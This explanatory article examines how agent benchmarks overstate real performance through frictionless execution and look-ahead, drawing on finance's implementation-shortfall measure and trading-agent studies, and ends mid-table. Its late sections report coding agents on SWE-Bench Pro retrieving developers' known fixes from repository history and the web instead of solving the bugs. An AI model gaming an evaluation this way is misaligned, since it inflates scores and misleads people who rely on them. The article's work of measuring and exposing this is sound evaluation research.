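# Unrealistic execution assumptions in AI agent benchmarks

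## What an agent benchmark measures and what it assumes about execution

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, searching the web, editing files or filling in forms. After each action, it reads the result and chooses its next step. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test agents and count their successes. Developers use the scores to track progress, and people deciding whether to adopt an agent often treat them as a forecast of how it will perform at work.

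That forecast depends on conditions that the benchmark's designers chose, often without writing them down. The test environment may not change while the agent thinks, and the agent's actions may always go through and be free. Agents in real use rarely work under such conditions, so the score can exceed any performance a user will see. Investors had the same problem decades ago, when trading strategies that made money in tests on past prices earned much less in the market. Finance researchers have since developed ways to measure this gap, and some of them also apply to agents.

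### One task, from instruction to grade

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent evaluation as giving an agent a task, an environment to act in and a set of tools. The agent acts over several rounds, and the benchmark automatically grades the outcome.

The widely used benchmark tau-bench includes tasks set at an airline help desk. Suppose a customer wants to move from a Friday evening flight to one on Saturday morning. The harness, the software that connects the model to the test environment, gives the model the request, the airline's rules and a list of tools for looking up bookings, searching for flights and changing bookings. The model calls the tool that looks up the booking, and the harness returns the record from a mock database. The model then searches the Saturday flights, checks the rules, chooses a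 seat and calls the tool that changes the booking, and the harness updates the database. A grading program compares the database with the state that the task's author marked as correct, and gives the task a 1 if they match and a 0 otherwise. The agent's score is the share of tasks that earned a 1.

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes bugs in open-source software, and the harness grades the fixes by running tests on the code. Some other benchmarks look for an expected phrase in the agent's answer or have a second language model judge it.

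### Four kinds of execution assumption

An execution assumption is a choice in a test's design about what the agent can know, how fast it acts, whether its actions succeed, or what they cost. The airline task includes all four kinds.

Information timing concerns what the agent may know at each moment. The customer's request has a date, but an agent with live web search might read a later page reporting that the airline cancelled the Saturday flight. Look-ahead is the finance term for using information that would not have been available at the time the test is meant to represent. *The mechanics of mutual fund trading*, a lecture slide, gives an ordinary example. US mutual funds get their daily price after the New York markets close at 4 p.m., and investors must send in their orders before then. At 3 p.m. an investor can only estimate the closing level, but an analyst who tests a strategy on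 historical data usually lets it use the exact closing figure.

The model's computation causes a delay, but the harness in effect pauses the clock during it. If the model computes for two minutes, the last Saturday seat is still available in the mock database. If the clock had kept running, another passenger might have taken it.

The call that changes the booking works every time in the mock database, but a real reservation system may time out, reject the request, or charge the customer without issuing the ticket. A grade of 0 or 1 also doesn't account for the computing bill, any charge for the tools, or the time the customer spends on the line.

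Friction is anything in real use that delays, alters, blocks or charges for an action, and a test without it is frictionless. Designers often remove friction on purpose. The checklist that Zhu and colleagues wrote for benchmark builders recommends freezing the environment at release and avoiding websites that keep changing. It also treats limits on how often an agent may call a service as something to manage, because such limits had stopped agents from completing tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. There are good reasons for this, since nobody can repeat a test that changes every week, and a failure caused by a server outage reveals little about an agent's ability. But servers do go down in real use, and a score from the frozen test doesn't reflect those outages.

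### Implementation shortfall

Finance has a similar puzzle. *Portfolio Execution*, a text on investment practice, points to dozens of strategies that seem to beat the market in studies, though very few of the managers who adopt them beat it. It argues that one important reason is that most studies leave out the difficulty and cost of carrying out the strategies.

Implementation shortfall is the result of a paper portfolio minus the result the investor actually obtained. *The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) gave this gap its usual name. The idea of comparing real with imaginary portfolios goes back to Jack Treynor in 1981, according to *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002). Leinweber defines a paper portfolio as one that holds every security the investor decided to hold, bought at the midpoint between the quoted buying and selling prices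 at the moment of decision. It pays no commission or tax, and its orders never move the price. The real portfolio bears these costs.

Hasbrouck's class notes, *Transaction costs* (2015), list four components of Perold's measure. Fees are commissions and taxes. Trading cost arises because buyers pay more than the midpoint and large orders push the price up further. Delay cost arises when the price moves before the investor can trade. Opportunity cost is the profit missed on orders that never fill.

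Hasbrouck works through an order to buy 10,000 shares when the midpoint is $20.035. The order fills in three pieces: 3,000 shares at $20.05, 2,000 at $20.06 and 5,000 at $20.08, for an average of $20.067. To bring in the other components, suppose the investor wanted 12,000 shares and made the decision earlier, when the midpoint was $20.00. The last 2,000 shares never fill, the price ends the day at $20.20, and the broker charges $50.

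| Component | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Delay cost | 10,000 × (20.035 − 20.00) | $350 |
| Trading cost | 10,000 × (20.067 − 20.035) | $320 |
| Opportunity cost | 2,000 × (20.20 − 20.00) | $400 |
| Fees | | $50 |
| Implementation shortfall | | $1,120 |

The total matches the definition. The investor earns 12,000 × $0.20 = $2,400 on paper, but only 10,000 × $0.133 − $50 = $1,280 in reality. The investor loses nearly half the paper profit despite being right about the stock.

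When an order fills completely, the algebra has a useful property, which *David vs Goliath (You against the Markets)* (2016) sets out. Write S for the number of shares, P₀ for the price at the decision and P_T for the final price. The paper return is S·P_T − S·P₀, and the real return is S·P_T minus the amount actually paid. Subtract one from the other and P_T drops out:

shortfall = amount paid − S·P₀

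When an order is completely filled, the measure does not depend on whether the stock later rose or fell, so gains from a good decision cannot mask bad execution. If some shares go unfilled, the measure also depends on the final price, which determines the opportunity cost of those shares.

Opportunity cost is also the easiest part to overlook. Hasbrouck imagines a hedge fund that sends 100 orders to buy at once and another 100 that wait for a lower price. On average, the immediate orders cost 5 cents a share more than the midpoint. The waiting orders that fill cost 5 cents less, but this comparison leaves out the ones that did not fill because the price rose. In a simple model where the price moves up or down a cent each minute and the fund must buy in the end, Hasbrouck gets the same average price of $10.00 for both policies. An evaluator who discards the agent runs that crashed or timed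 out and averages the rest makes the same mistake as a fund that counts only its filled orders.

Even the full measure is an approximation. Leinweber points out that the true cost of a trade is the difference between the price paid and the price that would have prevailed without the trade, and nobody can observe the second price. Measuring is still better than relying on intuition. Leinweber analysed 13,651 purchases, worth nearly $2 billion, that a large US pension fund made in 1991, and found that small orders which traders expected to be cheap accounted for a disproportionate share of the costs.

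### How much investors lose

The best-known illustration is Value Line, an investment newsletter that ranks stocks and whose publisher also ran a mutual fund. From 1979 to 1991, according to Leinweber, the newsletter's paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year and the real fund returned 16.1%. Leinweber writes that the fund made the trades the newsletter recommended, with a slight delay to avoid trading ahead of subscribers, and that the difference of about ten percentage points is the cost of implementation.

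Execution probably doesn't account for all of that gap. Hasbrouck's account of Perold's definition requires the paper and real portfolios to hold the same securities at all times, and it is doubtful that these two did. CBS News' *The Value Line Enigma* lists trading costs among the explanations for the funds' poor record, but adds that the funds may not have followed the newsletter's recommendations exactly. A press article, *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund*, describes a Value Line fund whose manager picked stocks instead of holding the top-ranked ones. Most of the gap disappeared in a later fund that tracked the rankings mechanically. According to a post on the blog Daily Speculations, that fund returned 4.6% a year, against 6.0% and 4.7% for two versions of the published results.

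*What You See is Not What You Get* (Patton and Weller, 2018) has much broader evidence, from 4,267 US mutual funds between 1970 and 2016. It studies factors, which are traits investors use to sort stocks. Momentum, for instance, means buying recent winners and selling recent losers, while value means buying stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounts. Patton and Weller first estimated how closely the returns of each fund, and of each portfolio on paper, moved with each factor. They then estimated how much return a unit of that exposure earned on paper and in the funds, and took the difference as the implementation cost.

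They estimate the loss for momentum at 7.2% to 7.6% a year, enough to eliminate most of the profit on paper. The loss was 2.6% to 4.1% for value and about zero for company size and the overall market factor. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because funds that can follow a factor cheaply tend to follow it more. The loss includes more than trading costs in the narrow sense. About half of the momentum figure comes from the funds' inability to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Funds also strayed from the textbook strategies, but those that followed them very closely still showed large gaps.

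Johansson, Sabbatucci and Tamoni (2025), in *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors*, built versions of five factors from funds that people can buy, and found that these trailed the theoretical versions by 2% to 4% a year. Trading and short-selling costs explained 58% of the gap. They interpret the rest as the opportunity cost of not holding the exact theoretical portfolio. Research Affiliates, in *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return (Unabridged)* (2017), found that end investors gained nothing from momentum and earned at most half the theoretical return on the market factor. Patton and Weller found almost no loss on the market factor. Fees may explain some of that disagreement, because Research Affiliates counts managers' fees among the costs, while Patton and Weller used returns before fees.

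The sharpest disagreement is over who does the trading. Patton and Weller cite work by Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz, who analysed more than $1 trillion of trades by a single large manager and found that momentum and value strategies remained profitable after trading costs. A strategy's shortfall therefore depends partly on who carries it out. Likewise, one should expect agents running the same model to lose more in one deployment than in another.

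### The same decomposition for an agent

Each component has a fairly natural counterpart in the airline task.

| Component | In a trade | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay cost | The price moves before the order arrives | Another passenger takes the seat while the model computes |
| Trading cost | The order fills at a worse price than expected | The change goes through, but at a higher fare |
| Opportunity cost | The order never fills | The booking call fails and the customer stays on the Friday flight |
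| Fees | Commissions and taxes | Computing, paid tools, staff time for checking |

The higher fare is an example of slippage, the difference between the result expected when an action was chosen and the result obtained when it took effect.

Look-ahead has no row because it does its damage earlier. Perold's paper portfolio begins with a decision that the investor could really have made at the time. An agent that has seen a later web page may make a decision that was never open to it, and then the paper result itself is wrong. In a backtest, which is a test on past events with known outcomes, this can easily be the largest error. The agent's version therefore needs one more term:

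score in the frictionless test − result in use = loss from look-ahead + loss from delay + loss from failed or altered actions + costs

An evaluator can estimate how much each assumption contributes to the shortfall by removing one at a time and rerunning the tasks. These contributions don't simply add up, because the same task can fail under more than one friction. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks without friction, 60 with a live clock, and 62 with a paused clock but unreliable tools. If three of the lost tasks are common to both runs, the two frictions together account for 15 lost tasks, not 18. Delay then accounts for ten of the 15 if the evaluator introduces it first, and seven if it comes second. A report that splits up a shortfall this way should give the order.

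This reflects a wider difference between prices, which are continuous, and task success, which is often yes or no. A buyer who pays three cents too much still owns the shares, whereas an agent that is three seconds late either still succeeds or fails the whole task. Small frictions can therefore have no effect on a score until they cross some threshold, and only an average over many tasks will show how close that threshold is.

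Agent benchmarks also have no market price that would put different losses in one unit. Suppose friction lowers a success rate by five percentage points and adds $2 of computing to each attempt. Adding the two losses together requires deciding what a finished task is worth. If it is worth $10, the lower success rate costs 50 cents per attempt, which is less than the added computing. If it is worth $1,000, the lower success rate costs $50 per attempt, and the added computing hardly matters.

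The hardest problem is that an agent may have no record of real use to compare with its benchmark score. Patton and Weller could measure trading costs because thousands of funds had followed these factors for decades, and they say their method cannot be applied to factors that managers have not yet had a chance to trade. Many agents are in the same position when their scores are published. An evaluator can compare a test with friction to one without, but the difference is only as accurate as the imitation of real conditions. Even after deployment, users may bring easier or harder requests than the benchmark did, while the comparison requires the same mix of tasks in both. The Value Line case shows how much such a mismatch can matter.

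### Faults that friction would not expose

Many benchmark scores are wrong for reasons unrelated to execution. Zhu and colleagues divide these faults into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success.

Zhu and colleagues' most striking example comes from tau-bench. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity rather than a grading error, because the agent could pass without looking anything up or understanding any ticket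 rules. Their example of failed outcome validity is SWE-bench Verified, where a faulty repair can pass an incomplete set of tests. Earlier work that they cite found that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

A simple way to tell such faults from execution assumptions is to imagine adding delays, blocked actions and fees to the benchmark. The do-nothing agent takes no actions, so it would keep its 38%, and its lead over the working agent would probably grow. An execution assumption can mislead even when the grading is correct. The agent did change the booking in the mock database, so a perfect grader would pass it. The error is in expecting the same call to work at a real airline.

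Some cases are hard to classify. In KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, the harness left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a fault in the environment, but it also gives the agent access to information that it would not have in real use.

Selection also inflates scores. If a team tries many configurations and publishes the best result, part of that result is luck, even when the grader is sound and the test conditions are realistic. Patton and Weller likewise separate selection from execution. They acknowledge the concern that many published factors are false discoveries, but give the strategies the benefit of the doubt and ask only whether anyone could have carried them out.

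## Slippage: when an action does not get the result the agent expected

Slippage is easiest to study in trading agents, which use a language model to read market data and decide what to buy and sell. In trading, slippage is the gap between the expected price and the price obtained, which researchers can write as a formula. By mid-2026 such agents routinely held real money, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), whose data include 3,505 user-funded accounts. But according to the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), evidence on how well agents carry out trades still comes mostly from backtests, replays of past data and dry runs. Many backtests assume that every order goes through in full at the closing price.

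### From an order to a price

A fill is the completion of all or part of an order at a particular price. The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Someone who buys immediately pays the ask, which is half the spread above the midpoint, and someone who sells immediately gets the bid, which is half the spread below it. Market impact is the price change an order causes, for instance when a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers.

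Simulators often add a participation cap, the largest fraction of the market's trading volume that one order may take. With a cap of 5% and a volume of one million shares, an order for 60,000 shares gets only 50,000, which is called a partial fill. Some simulators then keep the order open for the remaining 10,000 shares, and others cancel the remainder.

The closing price is a poor reference price for measuring these costs. *Transactions Costs*, a guide by Hedayati, Hurst and Stamelos of the investment firm AQR, describes a hypothetical purchase that pushes a stock's price from $80.05 to $84.98 at the close, before it falls back to $81.25 the next day. An investor who pays the closing price has a cost of zero when measured against the close, but $4.93 a share when measured against the price before the order. Backtests have a related flaw, because the agent's order was never placed and the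 historical close therefore doesn't include its impact.

Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, replaces the closing price with this one:

execution price = closing price × (1 ± [spread/2 + s₀ + κ·q/V + λ·v])

The sign is plus for purchases and minus for sales. The base slippage s₀ applies to every order. The order fills q shares out of a market volume of V, and κ sets how strongly the order's size moves the price. The last term grows with v, the difference between the period's highest and lowest prices divided by the closing price.

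Suppose the close is $100, the spread is 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent), the order takes 1% of the volume, and the price moved within a 2% range. The half-spread adds 10 basis points to the purchase price. With Xue's parameters, base slippage adds 2 (s₀), impact adds 15 (κ = 0.15, times 1%), and volatility adds 20 (λ = 0.1, times 2%). The total is 47 basis points, so the purchase fills at $100.47. A sale would fill at $99.53. With Xue's commission of 1 basis point per trade, an agent that bought and sold at an unchanged close would lose almost 1%, while a backtest that filled both orders at the close and charged no commission would show no loss.

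The impact term is the most uncertain part. In Xue's formula, an order four times as large has four times the impact per share. *AgenticAITA* (2026), which describes a cryptocurrency trading system, uses the square root of the order's share of volume, so the same increase only doubles the impact. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for portfolio agents, lets the evaluator choose among four impact models. Qu and Chen checked their commissions and spreads against fills from a broker's practice account, but could not check impact this way because practice orders do not move the market. Xue's paper describes its settings as stress tests and does not claim that they match any real market's costs.

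### Twelve policies on identical prices

Xue compared 12 policies, which are rules or models for choosing what to hold. Five used language models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. At each step, the model received recent prices and volumes, the portfolio and feedback on risk, and gave each asset a score from −1 to 1. The same code turned every model's scores into trades. The other seven were classical policies, such as buying and holding, following momentum, balancing risk across assets, and choosing at random.

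A simulator generated prices for two assets in calm, highly volatile and jump-prone markets. Each run began with $100,000 and lasted 12 decisions. Ten random seeds each fixed a price path, and every policy traded the same paths under six execution settings.

| Setting | Delay (periods) | Participation cap | Spread (basis points) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Default stress | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
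| Wider spread | 1 | 5% | 20 | 0.15 |
| Longer delay | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Tighter cap | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 20 | 0.30 |

All settings include the commission and base slippage, and all except near-ideal include the volatility term. Each of the 12 policies ran in three markets under six settings with ten seeds, for 2,160 runs. Another 302 runs repeated language-model policies to see how much their answers varied, bringing the total to 2,462.

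Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio, the average return per period divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The usual definition first subtracts the return on a safe asset, but Xue skips this step. Xue multiplies the ratio by √252, the usual conversion from daily to annual figures, which does not affect the ranking.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of policies and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

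tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one exactly reverses the other. Twelve policies form 66 pairs. In the volatile market, 40 pairs kept their order between the near-ideal and default-stress settings and 26 reversed, so tau was (40 − 26)/66, or 0.21. Tau was 0.52 in the jump-prone market and 0.82 in the calm market, which corresponds to about six reversed pairs in the calm market.

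These estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals, 0.00 to 0.52 for the volatile market and 0.48 to 0.94 for the calm one, overlap slightly, and the low figure comes from a very small test. When Xue kept 11 policies fixed and added assets in the volatile market, tau rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.71 with three or five and 0.85 with ten, though these intervals were also broad and overlapping. Longer runs showed no steady pattern. Testing the seven classical policies separately on real prices for exchange-traded funds and bitcoin gave values from 0.71 to 0.90. Rankings would probably change much less in a benchmark with many assets and clear gaps between agents than they did in the very small test.

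The reordering is partly explained by close scores. Whenever the Sharpe ratios of the first and fifth policies were within 0.6 of each other, tau was 0.42 or lower. In the calm market, that gap was between 1.4 and 2.2, and tau stayed above 0.72. Harsher settings did not always cause more reordering. In the volatile market, tau was 0.52 under the harsh setting, compared with 0.21 under default stress.

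### Why the Sharpe ranking moved most

Rankings by total return were steadier. Between the near-ideal and default-stress settings, tau for total return was 0.97 in the calm market, 0.70 in the volatile one and 0.61 in the jump-prone one.

The difference comes from the standard deviation, which Xue had to estimate from only 12 returns. Suppose a policy earns 1% in six periods and 2% in the other six. Its average return is 1.5%, and the ratio of average to standard deviation is about 3. Now suppose a delayed order causes one of the 2% periods to earn nothing and another to earn 4%. The total return is practically the same, but the ratio falls to about 1.5. In a volatile market, holding an asset one period later can easily cause a shift of this size.

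The top policies also changed. Under near-ideal execution in the volatile market, the top five were all classical. Under default stress, every language-model policy moved up two to seven places, and four entered the top five. GLM-5 went from sixth to first and DeepSeek from ninth to second, while the momentum policy fell from third to ninth.

This doesn't show that the language models traded better. They made 15 to 18 fills per run under default stress, against 18 to 20 for the classical policies, so they paid for somewhat fewer trades. The stressed setting also blocks some trades, which can help a policy that was trading too much, and DeepSeek's total return rose from 5.0% to 7.6%. But trading frequency explains only part of the change in rankings. Xue added a version of the risk-balancing policy that traded less often, and it still fell from first to sixth. The uncertainty ranges of the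 leading policies overlapped heavily in both settings, so neither ranking is good evidence of skill.

### Correcting a score after the run

Subtracting an estimated cost from each frictionless score, as *AgenticAITA* does with its dry runs, may not show how friction changes returns or rankings. In Xue's test, a policy's own fill rate and slippage cost explained less than 2% of the variation in how much return it lost or how many places it moved. A policy's rank also depends on how friction affects its rivals. The return loss probably also depends on timing, since a late order earns the next period's return, and neither fill rate nor slippage cost captures whether that return was better or worse.

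Friction also changes later decisions, because an agent whose order did not fill sees a different portfolio at the next step. Xue took a smaller set of nine policies, replayed their decisions from the near-ideal runs under default stress, and got a tau of 0.56. When the policies could decide again, tau fell to 0.44. Execution alone therefore changes the ranking, even when the decisions are fixed. The further drop may come from the changed decisions or from random variation in the model's answers.

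Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, recommend first charging costs to a fixed record of trades, to isolate the direct effect of those costs, and then rerunning the agent under any condition that would change its fills, cash or later actions. They also point out that even on a fixed record, higher fees do not always lower the Sharpe ratio, because fees that vary over time can make the returns more even.

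### How much return the agent loses

Xue's earlier paper, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), introduced TradeArena, the simulator behind the ranking experiment. In the paper's ablation, an experiment that changes only one component, a rule-based agent traded three synthetic assets over 120 periods under three kinds of execution.

| Execution | Return | Sharpe ratio | Fill rate |
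|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 48.6% | 8.9 | 96.5% |
| Realistic | 42.3% | 7.7 | 87.6% |
| Constrained, with delay | 33.0% | 5.8 | 72.2% |

The figures are averages over only three seeds, but the gap was similar across 30 seeds, with returns of 45.8% under ideal execution and 40.6% under realistic execution. The synthetic data is the more serious limitation because the simulator's author chose both the price patterns and the frictions.

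On historical prices for the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether from 2021 to 2026, the same kind of agent returned 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution. Buying and holding did slightly better than the agent under realistic execution, returning 14.3%. This was a single run on three volatile assets, and the size of the gap may not carry over to others. In a test of 40 hourly decisions on 51 stocks, adding delay raised the return from −1.4% to 2.0%, but over such a short period a late fill can get a better price by chance.

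Some evidence also comes from language-model agents tested on real prices. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several models play roles at a trading firm. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio on five stocks over a year was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

### When friction leaves the ranking intact

A benchmark designer could object that friction lowers everyone's score, so a frictionless test still identifies the best agent. Some simple algebra shows when this is true. Turnover is the value an agent trades divided by the value of its portfolio. If each unit of turnover costs c, then approximately:

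net return = gross return − c × turnover

If slippage costs a fixed fraction c of the value traded, agents with equal turnover lose the same amount and keep their order. An agent with a higher gross return and higher turnover than another falls behind once c exceeds the difference in their gross returns divided by the difference in their turnover. Suppose one agent earns 12% before slippage and turns over its portfolio 40 times, while another earns 10% and turns its portfolio over 10 times. The first agent falls behind when c exceeds 2%/30, or about 6.7 basis points.

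Several experiments support the objection in the cases where this algebra predicts it. *The Price of Thought* (2026) compares the same model trading with different amounts of reasoning. For GPT on numerical data, raising costs tenfold changed the estimated difference between two reasoning levels only from 3.53 to 3.62 basis points a day. In *CosmosAlpha* (2026), the leading method also had the lowest turnover, so it predictably kept its lead at every cost level from 0 to 20 basis points. The system in *TradingMoE* (2026) had turnover similar to its rivals' and kept its lead when costs doubled from 5 to 10 basis points, but above 30 basis points it and the other active strategies fell below the passive Nasdaq benchmark.

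The objection is weakest for comparisons with a passive portfolio, because a passive portfolio hardly trades. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with ten large US stocks from 2020 to 2024. Its "agent" is a fixed scoring rule that imitates a cautious language model, and Yao and Zheng also tested the rule without its news-like input.

| Strategy | Return at no cost | At 10 basis points | At 25 basis points |
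|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 147.1% | 130.7% | 108.1% |
| Agent without news-like input | 134.7% | 115.6% | 89.7% |
| Moving average | 124.2% | 109.8% | 89.9% |
| Buy and hold | 120.0% | 120.0% | 120.0% |

Buy and hold moves from last place to first. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Its trading strategy beat buy and hold when each trade cost 0.1%, returning 307.2% against 243.6%, but fell behind at 0.2%, returning 214.5%. Xue's buy-and-hold result also depends on an execution assumption, because the policy began in cash and had to pay trading costs on its first purchases. Under the harsh setting, starting with the shares already in place improved its return by 2.5 percentage points on average.

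Trading costs can also change how agents rank. In *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), five models built portfolios of S&P 500 stocks on 44 trading days, buying at the ask and selling at the bid. Before costs, Qwen3-Max earned 7.4% and GPT-4o-mini 6.8%, both ahead of the 5.8% from an index fund. After costs, they earned 4.8% and 5.1%, which reversed their order and put both behind the index. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed in first and second place, well ahead of the rest. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o-mini had similar turnover, so Qwen3-Max may have picked stocks with wider spreads. Each figure comes from one run, and the 0.3 percentage point difference between the two after costs could easily be chance.

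Even an identical cost can reverse the ranking of two agents by Sharpe ratio. Suppose one agent's returns average 0.5% per period with a standard deviation of 0.4%, and another's average 2% with a standard deviation of 2%. Their ratios before annualising are 1.25 and 1.00. If both pay 0.2% per period, the ratios become 0.75 and 0.90. The steadier agent loses its lead because the cost takes a larger share of its smaller return.

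The objection therefore holds for return rankings when agents trade similar amounts at similar prices, when the leader trades least, or when its lead is larger than any plausible difference in costs. Readers often cannot check these conditions. Xu and colleagues found that none of the 14 applicable trading studies fully documented its costs, and seven gave no cost information. Yao and Zheng could recover at least some information on costs or turnover from only 14 of 30 studies.

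Omitted trading costs can be large. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate that a cost of 10 to 20 basis points per round trip adds up to 25 to 50 percentage points a year for a system that trades daily. They also cite FinMem, a trading agent whose 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss in a re-evaluation. This is weaker evidence about costs because the re-evaluation also changed the test period.

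### A fare that changes before payment

Cai and colleagues write that overly optimistic simulators are a problem for many agents outside trading, but they measured only portfolios. At the airline help desk, the fare might rise from $180 to $205 between the agent's search and its payment, a slippage of $25. In a mock database with fixed fares, slippage is always zero.

Other parts of the trading formula have rough equivalents in booking. A booking fee that appears at checkout works like the half-spread, and an agent that buys the last cheap seats raises the price of the next one, which is market impact. A partial fill would be three seats for a family of four, which may be useless to them, so the grading criteria would need to specify whether the family would accept a split booking.

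To model the changing fare, an evaluator would first need to record real fares every few minutes to learn how often they change and by how much. The chance of a change would then depend on how long the model computes between search and payment. The simulator would also need the airline's rule for handling a fare change, since some sites show the new price and require confirmation, while others reject the payment. The task would also have to specify the most the customer will pay, so that the grader can reward an agent that stops and asks when the fare exceeds that limit.

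If the fare rises by $25 in 8% of bookings, the average slippage is only $2. But if each increase takes the fare over the customer's $200 limit, an agent that pays without checking the new fare breaks the instruction in 8% of cases. An agent that checks the final price can ask the customer first. Subtracting $2 from both agents' results would hide this difference, so the evaluator has to rerun the tasks with changing fares.

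## Look-ahead through tools, files and web search

An evaluator who replays recorded fares to test for slippage also has to hide later fares from the agent to prevent look-ahead. If the agent is deciding at 2 p.m. and its search tool returns the 3 p.m. fare, the agent can wait for a price drop that no customer could have foreseen.

The standard example in trading is a rule that uses a closing price to decide whether to trade, then trades at that same price. Suppose a rule buys a stock whenever it closes above $100. On Monday the stock closes at $103, and the backtest records a purchase at $103. But as with mutual fund orders, nobody knows the closing price in time to act on it, so the earliest the rule could have bought is at Tuesday's opening price. If the stock opens at $105, the backtest has credited the rule with $2 a share that no investor following it could have earned.

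### Point-in-time data

People in finance guard against look-ahead with point-in-time data, in which every record carries the date it became public. A simulated decision may use only records that were public before the as-of date, which is the simulated date of the decision.

The version of a record matters as much as its date. *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (Breitschwerdt, 2015) gives the example of Siemens's operating income for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2012. Siemens announced €7,044 million on November 8, changed this to €6,929 million in its audited report on November 28, and restated it as €6,372 million a year later. An ordinary database keeps only the latest figure and dates it to the end of the fiscal year. Analysts who use such a database usually add a lag, assuming that every figure became public a fixed number of days after the period ended. The table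 shows what a backtest run in September 2014 would have found, in millions of euros.

| As-of date | Public at the time | Ordinary database | With a 45-day lag | With a 75-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2012 | nothing | 6,372 | nothing | nothing |
| November 15, 2012 | 7,044 | 6,372 | 6,372 | nothing |
| November 30, 2012 | 6,929 | 6,372 | 6,372 | nothing |
| December 31, 2012 | 6,929 | 6,372 | 6,372 | 6,372 |

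The 45-day lag gets the timing about right but supplies a number that did not exist until a year later. The 75-day lag has the same flaw and also hides figures that investors already had in November. Restatements are common. Among more than 5,500 companies in developed markets, 78% changed their audited annual revenue at least once within 400 days. Breitschwerdt's employer and LSEG, which also calls lags imprecise, both sell point-in-time data. They profit from that conclusion, but the Siemens figures are enough to support it.

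Agents face the same two problems. A web page, like an ordinary database, usually shows only its latest version, while a code repository stores every version, including the later ones.

### Bugs that developers have already fixed

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks turn old bug reports into tests. The harness restores a project's code to its state before developers fixed the bug, and the agent has to fix it again. If the repository's history still contains later changes, the developers' fix is among the files on the agent's machine. An agent with web access can often find the fix on the project's public pages too.

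Poolside, a company that trains coding models, noticed this when one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to the model searching the stored history for the fix. After they removed the later history, they found agents looking for answers on code-hosting sites, in web archives and in package registries, where programmers download software libraries. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) concludes that all four agent benchmarks it uses were open to such searches to some degree. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for the contaminated SWE-bench Verified.

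Cursor, which sells a coding agent, measured the effect on scores in 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro without being given the pass/fail results. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and searched the repository's history for it in 9%.

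Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that hid the history until grading and blocked network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the study is hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

Counting retrieved fixes overstates how much they inflate a score. Successful runs that retrieved the fix made up about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but the score fell by only 14.1 points. Even if every lost task came from that group, Opus 4.8 Max could solve about three-quarters of the group without retrieving the fix.

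The 14.1-point drop is also only an approximate measure of look-ahead. The strict harness removed the project's earlier history and most web access along with the fix, so part of the drop may come from losing information a developer would have had. But it left package registries open, and a later release of a library can contain the fix, so some look-ahead may have remained.

Closing these channels also changed the ranking. For SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Cursor lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to eighth.

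In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of repository history from that of web access. They kept internet access off throughout and compared the public SWE-Bench Pro repositories with sanitized copies that lacked only the changes made after each task's starting point. Each model attempted all 731 tasks five times.

| Model | Public repositories | Sanitized repositories | Change (points) |
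|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
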